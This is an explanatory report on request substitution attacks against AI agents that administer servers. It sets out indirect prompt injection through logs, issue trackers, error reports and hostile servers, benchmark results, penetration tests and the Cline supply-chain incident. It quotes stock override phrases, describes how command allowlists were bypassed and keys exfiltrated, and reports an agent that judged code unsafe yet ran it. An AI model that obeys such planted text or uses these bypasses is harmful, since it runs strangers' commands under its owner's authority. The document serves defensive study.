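# Request substitution attacks on AI agents that automate systems, and the case for host-side controls

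## What is a request substitution attack, and what class of attack is it?

A request substitution attack replaces all or part of a user's request to an AI agent with someone else's, which the agent then carries out under the user's authority. These agents are large language models, programs trained to continue text, that companies have connected to tools so that the model's output starts processes, edits files and calls other services. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a paper on controlling such agents in large firms, lists software development, cloud administration and database operations among the work they can automate. An agent needs permission to do this work, and the attacker aims to use that permission for a purpose its owner did not choose.

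An attacker can succeed just by getting the agent to read a piece of text, without a password or knowledge of a flaw in the server's software. The agent then does the damage by running ordinary commands on an ordinary server, so the attack concerns system administrators as much as the people who train models.

### From a request to an action on the machine

Suppose a small company's web shop runs on one server and has begun to return errors. The owner asks an agent with administrator rights to find and fix the problem. The owner is the user, and the server with its operating system is the host. The administrator is whoever sets the limits on what the agent may do there, and may also be the owner. The harness is the program around the model, between it and the host. According to *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defence at this point, the harness registers tools, assembles the model's input,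 dispatches calls, handles approval prompts and manages sessions.

The work goes round in a loop:

1. The owner types the request.
2. The harness puts the request into one long text, together with the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any notes from earlier sessions. This text is the context.
3. The model continues the text. When it needs something from the host, the continuation takes the form of a tool call, a structured message with the name of a tool and its arguments. A likely first call in the web shop is a shell command that prints the latest lines of the error log.
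4. The harness passes the call on, and the host executes it with the agent's permissions.
5. The harness appends the result to the context, and the model chooses again, until it produces a closing message to the owner instead of another call.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's choice at step t as

a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

Here p is the user's prompt, M_t is the memory that persists between sessions, and Tr_{t−1} is the trajectory, the list of all earlier actions with the observation that followed each. The sign ~ means that the model f draws the action from a probability distribution, so one and the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. Executing the action changes the environment E and returns a new observation:

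(E_t, obs_t) = h(E_{t−1}, a_t)

The output of the second formula becomes part of the input to the first. The prompt stays the same, while the trajectory grows by an action and an observation at every step. After a few dozen commands on a busy server, the owner's two sentences are a very small part of the text the next action depends on, and most of the rest comes from the host's own files.

Some of those files contain text from strangers. For each visit, a web server commonly records the requested address and a string identifying the browser, both of which the visitor's machine supplies. Anyone who can open the shop's front page can therefore write a line into a file that the agent will read when it looks for the cause of the errors. Researchers have run experiments with log entries planted for agents to read.

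When a command arrives, the operating system on an ordinarily configured host compares the account that the process runs under with the permissions on the file, port or program that the command touches. An administrator account nearly always passes this check. A system call has no field for a purpose, so the host receives the same call from the same process with the same valid credentials whether the agent deletes a directory because the disk is full or because a stranger's log entry led it to. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the host user, whether that output follows the user's instructions, a tool's result or a downloaded skill (a reusable package of instructions). The paper describes this in terms of processor privilege levels, where ring 0 is the level reserved for the core of the operating system.

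Better authentication does not prevent request substitution. As *KedgeFlow* points out, authenticating the caller establishes who sent a request, but not whether anyone approved it or whether its parameters still match what they approved. Web services have the same problem as operating systems. In the threat model of *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a study of browser agents, the service acts on any request that arrives in the user's session, and the agent works inside that session.

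### A working definition, and the terms already in use

Let r be the user's request and c everything else in the context. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, r is the prompt p, and c consists of the trajectory and the memory. Let s be the true state of the host, and let W(r, s) be the set of actions that r warrants in that state. The model chooses an action a based on r and c. The host then executes an action a′, which should be the same as a. A request substitution occurs when a′ lies outside W(r, s) because an attacker either controlled some part of c or changed a into a′ before the host executed it.

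The condition about the attacker excludes mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong directory through its own error, and misuse, where the owner orders the agent to do something harmful.

W depends on the true state of the host, not on what the agent believes. Suppose false log entries indicate that the shop's payment module is corrupt, and the agent removes it. Given what the agent believed, removal might have been a sensible repair. But the module was working, and the owner lost it because a stranger wanted it gone.

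W is the weak point in the definition, because an English sentence does not list the actions it permits. "Repair it" surely covers restarting the web server and surely does not cover mailing the customer table to an outside address, but two sensible owners could disagree about whether it covers installing a new package or opening a port in the firewall. *The Agent Clicks Approve* handles this by checking the authority that a completed request conferred against the "envelope" of the user's task. In one of its scenarios, the user's task covers registering a webhook (an address to which a service sends automatic messages when something happens), but not the particulars of the registration the agent completes. A test that looked only at the kind of action would pass this registration.

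The substitution can happen at three points, and the web shop offers an example of each.

An attacker can plant instructions in text the agent reads, such as a log line containing a sentence worded as a step in the repair. If the agent follows that sentence, the host executes a command the attacker chose.

An attacker can plant false data in what the agent reads. For example, a log line can appear to record a fault that does not exist, or attribute a fault to a component that works. The line contains no instruction, but the agent reasons soundly from it to a wrong conclusion.

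Some substitutions happen after the model has chosen a harmless command, and perhaps after the owner has approved it. Something between the model and the host replaces an argument, a file or the tool that a name refers to. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) explains how this can happen under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The model returns a tool's name and arguments, but the ordinary call does not record which version of the tool the model was shown. If an update or a reconnection changes the program that the name refers to, a call that is still correctly formed can have a different effect.

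"Request substitution" is not an established term. Searches of preprints and the web found no text that applies it, or the alternative "task tampering", to AI agents. Existing terms in the literature cover parts of the concept.

The best known of them concern the text that the agent reads. OWASP (2025), a non-profit whose ranked lists of software risks many companies use as a checklist, lists "Agent Goal Hijack" as ASI01 in its Top 10 for agentic applications. Its example is hidden prompts that made copilots, assistants built into office and programming software, silently leak data. The US standards agency NIST uses "agent hijacking" to mean planting harmful instructions in material an agent is likely to read, so that the agent does damage its user never intended. NIST counts this as a form of indirect prompt injection. Both names suggest that the attacker takes over the agent's goal, which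 describes a planted instruction well but false data less well, because an agent misled about the state of the payment module is still pursuing the owner's goal.

The terms for changes made after the choice are newer and have not settled. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses "post-approval substitution" when the call that executes is not the one somebody approved. It defines an approval as substitutable if a response given for one effect lets an adversary execute a different one, which is the condition a′ ≠ a with an approval in between. *KedgeFlow* describes "parameter substitution", in which an agent with approval to drain a test node (move the work off it) presents the valid permission with a production database node as the target. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) uses "approval-preserving action substitution" for a replacement that changes what the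 action means but keeps the expected form and the visible approval intact.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) covers agents that pass requests to other agents, and describes a family of "request-integrity attacks" that modify the request's text or its protected metadata. In such an attack, the request itself has changed before the last agent in the chain begins its loop. The definition still covers this case as long as r means the request the user gave, not the one that agent received.

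None of these terms covers all three points. The broader phrase is useful to someone defending a host, because in every case the host receives a command that has valid credentials but that the user's request does not justify.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew the general form of the problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes it through what Hardy called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can run, was installed in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to files in SYSX, because it stored statistics there on how customers used the programming language. According to a summary by EPFL, the technical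 university in Lausanne, SYSX also held the system's billing information in a file called BILL. One customer ran the compiler and named BILL as the file for the debugging output.

The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, although the customer did not. UT Austin's lecture *The Confused Deputy* traces the access check. The operating system tests whether the compiler may write to the file, the test succeeds, and debugging information overwrites the billing records. Every component worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the system, and its request to open the file did not specify which it was using.

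The case carries over to the web shop almost part by part.

| Tymshare | The web shop |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| Permission to write in SYSX, for the sake of the statistics | Administrator rights, for the sake of the repair |
| A customer who may run the compiler but may not touch the billing file | A visitor who may open the shop's pages but may not change the server |
| The file name in the debugging option | The text in the log |
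| The check "may the compiler write here?" | The check "may this process do this?" |
| Overwritten billing records | A changed configuration, a deleted module, a copy of the customer table |

Two differences make the agent's case harder. The visitor to the shop has no authority to give the agent orders, whereas Hardy's customer had authority to give the compiler orders but gave one that exceeded that authority. The visitor also never addresses the agent directly, and instead leaves text in a file, possibly days before the agent opens it.

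The deputy is also different. The compiler was a fixed program with one identifiable fault, and its engineers could have added a rule that debugging output never goes into SYSX. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), which applies Hardy's idea to services that several customers share, describes the language-model version as a deputy whose choices are not deterministic and whose instruction channel the adversary shares. Its fault is not in any single line of code that engineers could correct. The paper therefore assumes that the attacker completely controls the agent's behaviour, and requires the security goal to hold anyway. A defence that meets this requirement works however often injections succeed. The assumption is severe for a system that resists many attacks in practice, but it means the guarantee still holds when the model changes.

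Hardy's subtitle was "why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is a reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. In a capability system, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the customer didn't have. According to EPFL's summary, capability systems protect against the confused deputy, but systems that rely on access-control lists, where each file has a list of who may use it, do not. Capabilities only partly solve the problem for agents. The Tymshare customer named a file, but the shop owner says "find out why and repair it" without naming any resource, so the agent has to hold broad rights before anyone knows which of them the repair will need.

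### Indirect prompt injection

The most common way to confuse this kind of deputy is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material that the agent will read, so that the model acts on it as an instruction. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reports that indirect prompt injection is widely considered the top security threat to AI agents. In direct injection, the attacker instead types the instruction into the agent's prompt.

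The attack works because of how the harness builds the context. The owner's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of the log all end up in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model computes its continuation from the whole sequence. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), a collection of tests for attacks on agents, writes the simplest form of injection as

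x̃ = x^t ⊕ x^e

where x^t is the original text, x^e is the attacker's instruction, and ⊕ means that one follows the other. In a direct injection x^t is the user's instruction, and in an indirect one it is the response of a tool. The formula is the same in both cases, and the result is a single string.

Harnesses label each part of the context as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others. But the labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and training produces only a tendency, strong or weak, to treat the text after each label differently. No component between the context and the choice of action enforces the distinction. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and prevent anything stored there from running, but the ordinary working of a language model includes no equivalent safeguard.

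Even if developers could make the labels perfectly reliable, so that the model could always identify which words came from the log, part of the difficulty would remain, because whether a sentence is an attack depends on the user's request and can't be determined from the sentence alone. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains an instruction to send the completed report to the address below. That instruction is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out what the document instructs.

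In repair work, error messages often recommend a remedy. For example, a program may report a missing component and give the command that installs it. A competent human administrator often follows such advice. An agent that never acted on anything in a log would be safe from instructions planted there, but it would not be much use for finding out why a shop returns errors. Siu and colleagues describe this trade-off for file deletion. Blocking every request to delete a file stops legitimate clean-up along with the attack, but allowing every request lets an attack destroy data.

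Their own answer is to define the attack by its context. An action is secure when it satisfies four conditions together:

- The agent pursues an objective that the user authorised (task alignment).
- The individual action serves that objective (action alignment).
- The instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source (source authorisation).
- Information flows only where permissions allow (data isolation).

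An indirect prompt injection occurs when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This definition correctly excludes the helpful error message, because its advice serves the repair even though it comes from an unauthenticated file. Checking the conditions requires knowing which part of the context caused the action, where that part came from and what the user's objective was. Siu and colleagues represent this knowledge by "oracle functions", theoretical ideals that may have no perfect implementation, because one would have to infer the answers from the workings of a neural network. Their definition also requires an instruction that the agent followed. A log entry that only reports a false fault contains no instruction, so that kind of substitution is not indirect prompt injection as they define it, even though the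 shop owner's loss may be the same.

Indirect injections vary in ways that affect how visible a substitution is. Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions, each with two values. An injection can disrupt the user's original task or preserve it, and can stay on the topic of the user's request or leave it. The owner of the web shop would soon notice if the agent dropped the repair to do something unrelated. An injection that stays on topic and preserves the task is much harder to notice, because the errors stop and the agent reports success, even though one of the twenty commands it ran came from the stranger. Other dimensions cover whether the instruction takes effect only under a certain condition, whether the attacker has split it across several inputs, and whether it is meant to alter the agent itself, for instance by writing a rule into memory that takes effect in a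 later session.

Even a source labelled as trusted can contain an injection. Chang and colleagues count an instruction as an injection when a malicious coworker sends it in an internal email that the system treats as trusted. Similarly, an administrator might reasonably class the shop's log as internal because the server's own software writes it, but part of every line comes from outside.

### Jailbreaking, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery

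Prompt injection and jailbreaking, which people often mention together, differ in who the attacker is. The person who types the prompt is the attacker in a jailbreak, trying to get past the safety rules that the developer gave the model, but is the victim in a request substitution. Developers counter jailbreaks by training models to refuse harmful requests, but a substituted request may not look harmful. Administrators restart services, change lines of configuration and copy files to other machines every day. In a request substitution, such an action is wrong because the owner did not ask for it, and training a model to reliably refuse to help with weapons does not teach it to detect that.

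SQL injection is the closer technical parallel. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a string, the visitor can supply input that the database parses as part of the command. Request substitution by planted instruction is similar, because data is treated as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never parses the input as a command. This works because SQL has an exact grammar and the programmer knows in advance which parts are commands. Natural language has no such grammar, and an agent is useful because it can act on what it finds in text that nobody wrote in advance.

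Cross-site request forgery resembles the attack most closely in its effect on the host. A user who is logged in to one website opens a hostile page on another, and that page makes the user's browser send a request to the first site. The browser attaches the user's session, so the site accepts the request. The browser is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. GCVE's *CWE 352*, the entry for this weakness in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes an attacker tricking a client into making an unintentional request that the server treats as authentic.

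Websites use tokens to defend against forged requests. Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *web based attacks* explains that the site puts a random value into each form as a hidden field and rejects any submission without the matching value. A hostile page does not know the value, so its forged request fails. An agent passes this check because it opens the genuine form, as the user would, and submits it with the genuine token. The adversary in *The Agent Clicks Approve* has no session in the user's account and cannot alter the browser or the network, but does not need to, because the agent sends a real request from a real session. The token shows that the request came through the site's own form, but not who wanted the agent to submit it.

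### Taxonomies of attacks on agents

Researchers have sorted the attacks on agents in several ways. One of the more recent attempts, by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, covers sources up to July 2026. The team screened 186 candidate sources, kept 98, and drew from them 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards. They assign each attack to one of eight classes according to the mechanism that decides its success:

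- prompt injection and action hijacking
- attacks on tools, the Model Context Protocol and the action layer
- poisoning of memory and of the document stores that agents search
- attacks between agents
- backdoors that a trigger activates
- attacks on agents that operate computers or write code
- attacks through skills and the software supply chain
- manipulation of goals, tasks and planning

Request substitution is not in the list because the list sorts attacks by mechanism, and request substitution is a result that several mechanisms can produce. An instruction in the shop's log belongs to the prompt-injection class. A tool that somebody has altered while keeping its name belongs with the attacks on tools. Log entries that mislead the agent about the fault fit most closely, though loosely, in the last class, which covers manipulation of goal selection, task state or planning logic rather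 than ordinary instruction-following.

Attacks on tools and the action layer make up the largest share of the 284 attacks, while more papers discuss prompt injection than any other class. Neither finding measures how often such attacks happen. Truong-Le and colleagues count an attack once, however many victims, models or wordings the sources report, so a method criminals used against ten thousand shops would count the same as one a laboratory demonstrated once. The search also shaped the sample: 50 of the 186 candidates came from queries about skills and supply chains, and 8 from queries about attacks between agents. The figures on defences are more informative about the state of knowledge. The sources link safeguards to attacks in 660 cases, but someone directly assessed the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of these, about 42%.

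*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks differently, by the layer of the system they target and how long they take to show. It places 116 papers on a grid of seven layers and four time classes. Chu acknowledges that a single author classified all the papers and that the search systematically left out talks at hacker conferences, vendors' advisories and reports by red teams (testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf), where one would expect to read about attacks on deployed systems. Chu traces every surveyed attack on the tool-execution layer to one cause, "principal trust inversion", a diagnosis similar to Hardy's. In computer security, a principal is the party on whose authority a program acts.

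## How can instructions hidden in logs, files and web pages replace the user's request?

A stranger who wants the web shop's agent to run a command can begin by causing an error. The stranger pastes a long text into the delivery-note field of the order form. The text reads like a note from the company's technicians, with a cause, the number of a repair procedure and a command that supposedly fixes the fault. The shop's software fails to process the text and records the failure in its log, quoting the input. When the owner asks the agent why the shop returns errors, the agent prints the end of the log, and the model's next tool call contains the stranger's command, which the host runs with administrator rights.

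### What has to go right for the attacker

The text first has to reach the log mostly intact, and programmers often make this easy. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack*, a benchmark for this attack, that applications typically log an error together with the input that triggered it. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's machine, had such a flaw until February 2026. According to Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026), the program copied two headers of a failed connection request into its log without filtering them. A sender who had not logged in could fit almost 14,800 characters into these headers. A length limit leaves less room for a persuasive story, and escaping special characters stops a sender from forging the start of a new log record, but neither keeps out a short instruction in plain English.

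The agent must then read the planted line, and the attacker does not control when that happens. The error makes it more likely, because it gives the owner a reason to send the agent to the log. The attacker can also repeat the failed order to keep the line near the end of the file. In some products, a routine question is enough to make the agent read the planted text. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes an attack on Google's assistant for cloud customers. The assistant read planted log text when a user asked, for example, which cloud function had run last.

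Next, the model has to treat the line as an instruction. Eye Security's attempt on OpenClaw failed at this point. When the researchers asked the agent to debug its own installation, it read their text, warned of a possible prompt injection and did nothing further. They still thought a determined attacker with time to experiment could write something more convincing.

Finally, the attack succeeds only if the agent has a tool that can run the command and permission to use it, and nobody intervenes. Gemini Cloud Assist mainly wrote summaries, so one likely harm was a link to a phishing page, though Tenable also warned of unauthorised actions through services connected to the assistant. Users were unlikely to notice the planted text, because they saw the full log entry only after clicking "Additional prompt details". Google responded by no longer making links in log summaries clickable.

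As a chain of probabilities, the attack looks like this:

P(substitution) = P(logged) · P(read | logged) · P(followed | read) · P(executed | followed)

Most laboratory tests estimate the third factor. Researchers give the agent both the text and the tools, so the measured success rates are higher than an attacker could expect against a randomly chosen server.

### LogJack

Shah, an independent researcher, wrote 42 texts, surrounded each with realistic operational content, and stored them as real resources in Amazon's cloud. Seventeen are entries in CloudWatch, Amazon's general log service. Eight are error reports in a store for configuration data, eight are output from automated software builds, six are logs of Lambda functions (short programs that Amazon runs on demand), and three are events from CloudTrail, the record of actions taken on an account. Ten of the 42 contain no attack and serve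 as controls.

The 32 attacks have five goals: raising the attacker's permissions, copying data out, changing configuration, creating new resources, and making the agent run code the attacker chooses (remote code execution). Shah also sorted them by difficulty. Obvious attacks contain a phrase such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Disguised ones imitate operational writing and cite invented procedure numbers. Obfuscated ones split the command over several lines or bury it in structured data.

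Eight models each processed every text five times, for 160 attack trials per model under each of three system prompts. The "active" prompt told the model it could run commands to investigate and fix issues. The "passive" prompt told it to report its findings without executing fixes, and the "encouraged" prompt told it to execute any fix it identified. The harness intercepted every command, so nothing took effect, and ended the conversation at the first dangerous one. Shah counted a hijack only when the first dangerous command matched the planted command word for word. A looser measure counted any dangerous command.

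Under the active prompt, the models differed enormously:

| Model | Ran the planted command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless controls | Flagged the injection (of 160) | Remote code execution (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 10 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 15 | 22 |
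| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 14 | 8 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 16 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 34 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 128 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 115 | 0 |

The two Claude models flagged most of the injections and never ran the attacker's code, but they still ran dangerous commands in 15.6% and 19.4% of trials. None of Sonnet's dangerous commands was the planted one. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands on the harmless control logs, which suggests that the planted text influenced its repairs even though it had refused to follow the explicit instruction. Opus's results are harder to interpret because it ran dangerous commands slightly more often on the controls than on the poisoned logs. Some of the controls are reports of resolved incidents that list the commands somebody ran at the time. Shah included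 them to test whether a model would run those commands again, which can damage a host even without an attacker.

Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one text as suspicious and removed the address the command would have sent data to, but still ran the rest, which modified a production setting. Devstral justified running a planted permissions change with the words "The resolution is documented in the logs", and ran it in all five trials.

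Wording mattered a great deal. GPT-4o ignored one of the obvious texts in all five trials and obeyed one of the disguised texts in all five. Repeated trials of one text tend to come out the same way, so an attacker gains more from finding a new wording than from repeating an old one. Ten planted lines, each with Opus's 8.8% chance of success, would have about a 60% chance of at least one success (1 − (1 − 0.088)^10) only if their outcomes were independent. Shah's confidence intervals also treat the 160 trials as independent, so they are probably too narrow. The interval for Sonnet's 0% rate runs up to 2.3%, and it covers only the wordings one person thought of.

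The passive prompt's one sentence of instruction greatly reduced hijacks, to 30.0% for Llama, 1.9% for Gemini and below 1% for every other model. However, the agent then reports the problem to the web shop's owner instead of fixing it. The encouraged prompt increased remote code execution for every model that had shown any, except Llama, for which it fell from 29 of 30 trials to 19.

Shah also ran the texts through four injection filters, three of them from the large cloud providers. The filters recorded their verdicts without blocking anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI each caught one of the 32 attacks, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool results, so it never examined the logs. The other three caught the same attacks once Shah removed the log formatting. According to Shah, the filters missed the formatted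 attacks because developers train such classifiers on blunt phrases like "ignore previous instructions", and because timestamps, service names and procedure numbers make the text look like ordinary operations. He reported the gap to Google, which replied that its reward programme does not cover bypasses of safety filters.

Shah's benchmark reports rates by model but not by type of log, so it doesn't show whether build output is more dangerous than an error report. He wrote all the texts himself, identified dangerous commands with search patterns he had not validated, and did not test any debugging agent that a company uses in production. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, so their rates are weak evidence about newer models. The results for the two most resistant models are more informative, because they show that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities.

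### When the model can only give an opinion

An agent without tools for changing the host can still do harm. Many companies employ security analysts to read logs and alerts and decide which of them point to an intrusion, and some now have a model read them first. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studies a model in this role. The model could label a log entry as benign or malicious, summarise an incident or recommend a response, but it could not run commands, call tools or delete evidence.

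This is easier for an attacker than the web shop case because it doesn't require an error. Security software records hostile traffic by design, so an attacker can send a single request that contains both the attack on the server and an instruction for the model to ignore that attack.

Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log entries for each condition, 120 of them malicious. They planted a sentence in one field of each malicious entry and gave all the entries to GPT-4o mini. They tested four kinds of sentence on three tasks, with four ways of preparing the input or restricting the output, for 48 combinations in all. Crude orders to ignore previous instructions never made the model label a malicious entry benign. Sentences that claimed to come from a security administrator made it mislabel 68% of entries when the researchers took no precautions. Imitations of the log's own structure, such as a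 false end of the log followed by a verdict, changed only 17% of labels but distorted 96% of summaries.

Those distorted summaries would be hard to catch. In the 96% condition, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but never stated outright that an entry was benign. In another case, it described an obvious SQL injection as "routine application traffic". A monitor that looked for false "benign" labels would have missed nearly all of this. When asked to recommend a response, the model went wrong less often, in at most 39% of cases, but each time it advised taking no action on a real attack.

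The precautions lowered the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, but adding another precaution did not always help. Marking each field as untrusted data cut the success rate of the false-administrator attack on labels to 15%, but also restricting the model to fixed answers raised it to 33%. With 120 entries per condition, the margin of error is about seven to nine percentage points, so this difference is probably real. The study covers only one small model and synthetic logs.

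Such a model doesn't replace any command, and a human analyst may still overrule it. But if the owner of the web shop acts on its advice, the stranger has still decided what happens to the server. Some of the planted sentences are only partly instructions. One claims that somebody has already approved the entry and then asks the model to label it benign, and the claim alone might have misled the model.

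### Issue trackers and repositories

Programmers record faults in an issue tracker, and on public projects anyone with an account can open an issue. An agent that repairs code reads these issues as descriptions of its work, so instructions fit more naturally in an issue than in a log.

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their IBM Research team ran on proprietary agents in 2025. A penetration test is an attack that the owner of a system commissions to find its weaknesses. Most earlier work had examined open-source agents, which largely left open whether commercial products with formal security reviews would do better.

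One of the products was an assistant that repaired faults in code repositories on GitHub. When a repository's owner tagged an issue, the assistant copied the repository, read the issue and all its comments, looked for the cause and proposed a change. Eykholt and colleagues found that an outsider with permission only to open issues could control this process. The assistant compared the error report in the issue with the code, and when the two did not match, it often treated the report as correct. An attacker could therefore invent an error and tell the assistant to alter its copy of the code until the error made sense. The altered copy then influenced the repair the assistant recommended. When an attack failed, the assistant explained in public comments what it had done, so attackers could practise on their own repositories.

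The product's developers had relied on the owner's review, and considered an owner who tagged an issue to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub displays issues as formatted text, and its formatting language lets a writer include passages that do not appear on the page. The assistant read the raw text, including hidden instructions that the owner could not have found by rereading the page before approving the issue.

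The developers' other protection was a list of permitted shell commands, compiled from those the assistant often used in benchmark tests. The software also checked for banned options and blocked output redirection. However, two of the permitted utilities can start other programs through little-known features, and the developers had banned only the best-known way of doing this. The software also skipped the check for forbidden commands if a command matched the permitted list, so an attacker could append a forbidden command to a permitted one. The testers used these gaps to run their own code on the machine that hosted the assistant and connect from it to an outside server. From there they could reach cloud storage containing copies of other customers' repositories. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

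The team's other test was of a platform on which customers design their own agents. The attacker was the customer, so this was not request substitution as defined here, but the result still matters to anyone whose agent runs on such a platform. The model identified the code the testers requested as potentially unsafe, then wrote and executed it. Its container did not limit outgoing connections, and files from one session remained available to later ones.

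Eykholt and colleagues give no success rates. Access to the source code sped up their work, though they judge that a determined outsider could have inferred the same things. Two products are too few to characterise an industry, but they show that text in an issue can compromise a company's host even when the company has both a human approval step and a command filter.

### Servers that answer a security agent

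Instructions planted in a log entry or an issue stay there until an agent reads them, whereas a hostile server can send instructions as soon as an agent connects. This is a particular problem for agents that test other people's systems for weaknesses, because their job is to contact machines that may belong to an attacker.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, attacked CAI, an open-source agent, with a web server they controlled. The server first returned ordinary headers. When the agent fetched the page, it found a notice addressed to the system about a security vulnerability in the page, with an encoded command for exploiting it. CAI had standing instructions to exploit weaknesses automatically where it could. It announced that it had found a vulnerability, decoded the command to see what it did, and prepared to run it. The researchers then intercepted the command,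 which would have given the server's owner control of the agent's machine. In a related demonstration, the agent sent its environment variables, including an access key, to the test server.

The planted request fit the task, since a security tester is supposed to find and investigate suspicious commands. CAI already labeled its tool results with an instruction to treat them as data, but this did not help. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning believe the label even made the text look more trustworthy, although they did not run the comparison needed to show this.

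The researchers tried 14 attack variants ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded (91.4%). Direct commands worked every time, encoded commands worked in 39 of 40 attempts, and instructions hidden in comments, the weakest category, worked in seven of ten. The average attack took about 20 seconds. After the researchers added their own protections, including pattern checks on web responses and on files the agent writes, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. But the same team designed both the attacks and the defence, and nobody tried to write a new attack to get around the defence. The researchers call the protection fragile and expect new model capabilities to open ways around it.

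### Outside the laboratory

Nearly everything above happened in tests that the system's owner had agreed to or that touched only the researchers' own machines, but a June 2026 demonstration went further. Sentry collects error reports from applications, and each customer's website contains a public key that anyone can use to submit a report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes sending false reports that contained a supposed fix. The Hacker News (2026) explains that when a developer asked a coding agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent would fetch the false report and run the command planted in it with the developer's privileges.

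Tenet, a security company, counted 2,388 exposed organisations. It says that more than 100 agents acted on its false errors in controlled testing, at organisations ranging from independent developers to a Fortune 500 company. These figures are Tenet's own. They suggest that the attack works on agents as people configure them in practice, but they do not show that any criminal has used it.

The best-documented incident concerns Cline, a coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to answer new issues in Cline's public repository. This agent could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue. The harness copied the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) calls this setup "functionally equivalent to giving every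 GitHub user shell access".

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on 1 January 2026 (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). He had tested the attack on a copy of the repository, using an issue title that told the agent to install a helper package before continuing its work. The agent installed it in every attempt. The harmful code was inside the package and ran during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect it. The agent's job had few permissions on GitHub, but it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could plant files in that cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

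Cline did not respond for over five weeks, and in that time somebody else noticed the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered from public archives an issue that a stranger had opened on 28 January (UTC). Its title closely followed the tests Khan had run in a publicly visible repository. The stranger closed the issue after about five minutes and renamed it "user error". Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within half an hour. But when Cline replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong one and left active a working key for npm, the main distribution site for JavaScript software.

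On 17 February someone used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an instruction to also install OpenClaw. The release stayed available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

The attacker probably used the issue to steal the key, but this is not certain. Bargury attributes the theft with high confidence to the account that opened the issue. Khan saw signs of tampering in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, but could not establish that the intruder had come in through the issue agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the key was stolen.

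People also disagree about how serious the result was. Rizwan calls the payload benign, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the same account had attacked a test repository that another company had set up for bug hunters. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, nevertheless lists the release as malicious code, and the intruder could have used the same key to publish anything. The intruder's motive made little difference to users on the day, because they had installed one agent and received a second that they had not asked for, with broad access to their machines.

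A repair agent can encounter pages from the wider web when it looks up an error message. The best evidence about these pages comes from Google, whose threat researchers reported in April 2026 on a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. The researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Google's model Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place in its document, and checked the remainder by hand. Most of the raw matches were articles about prompt injection.

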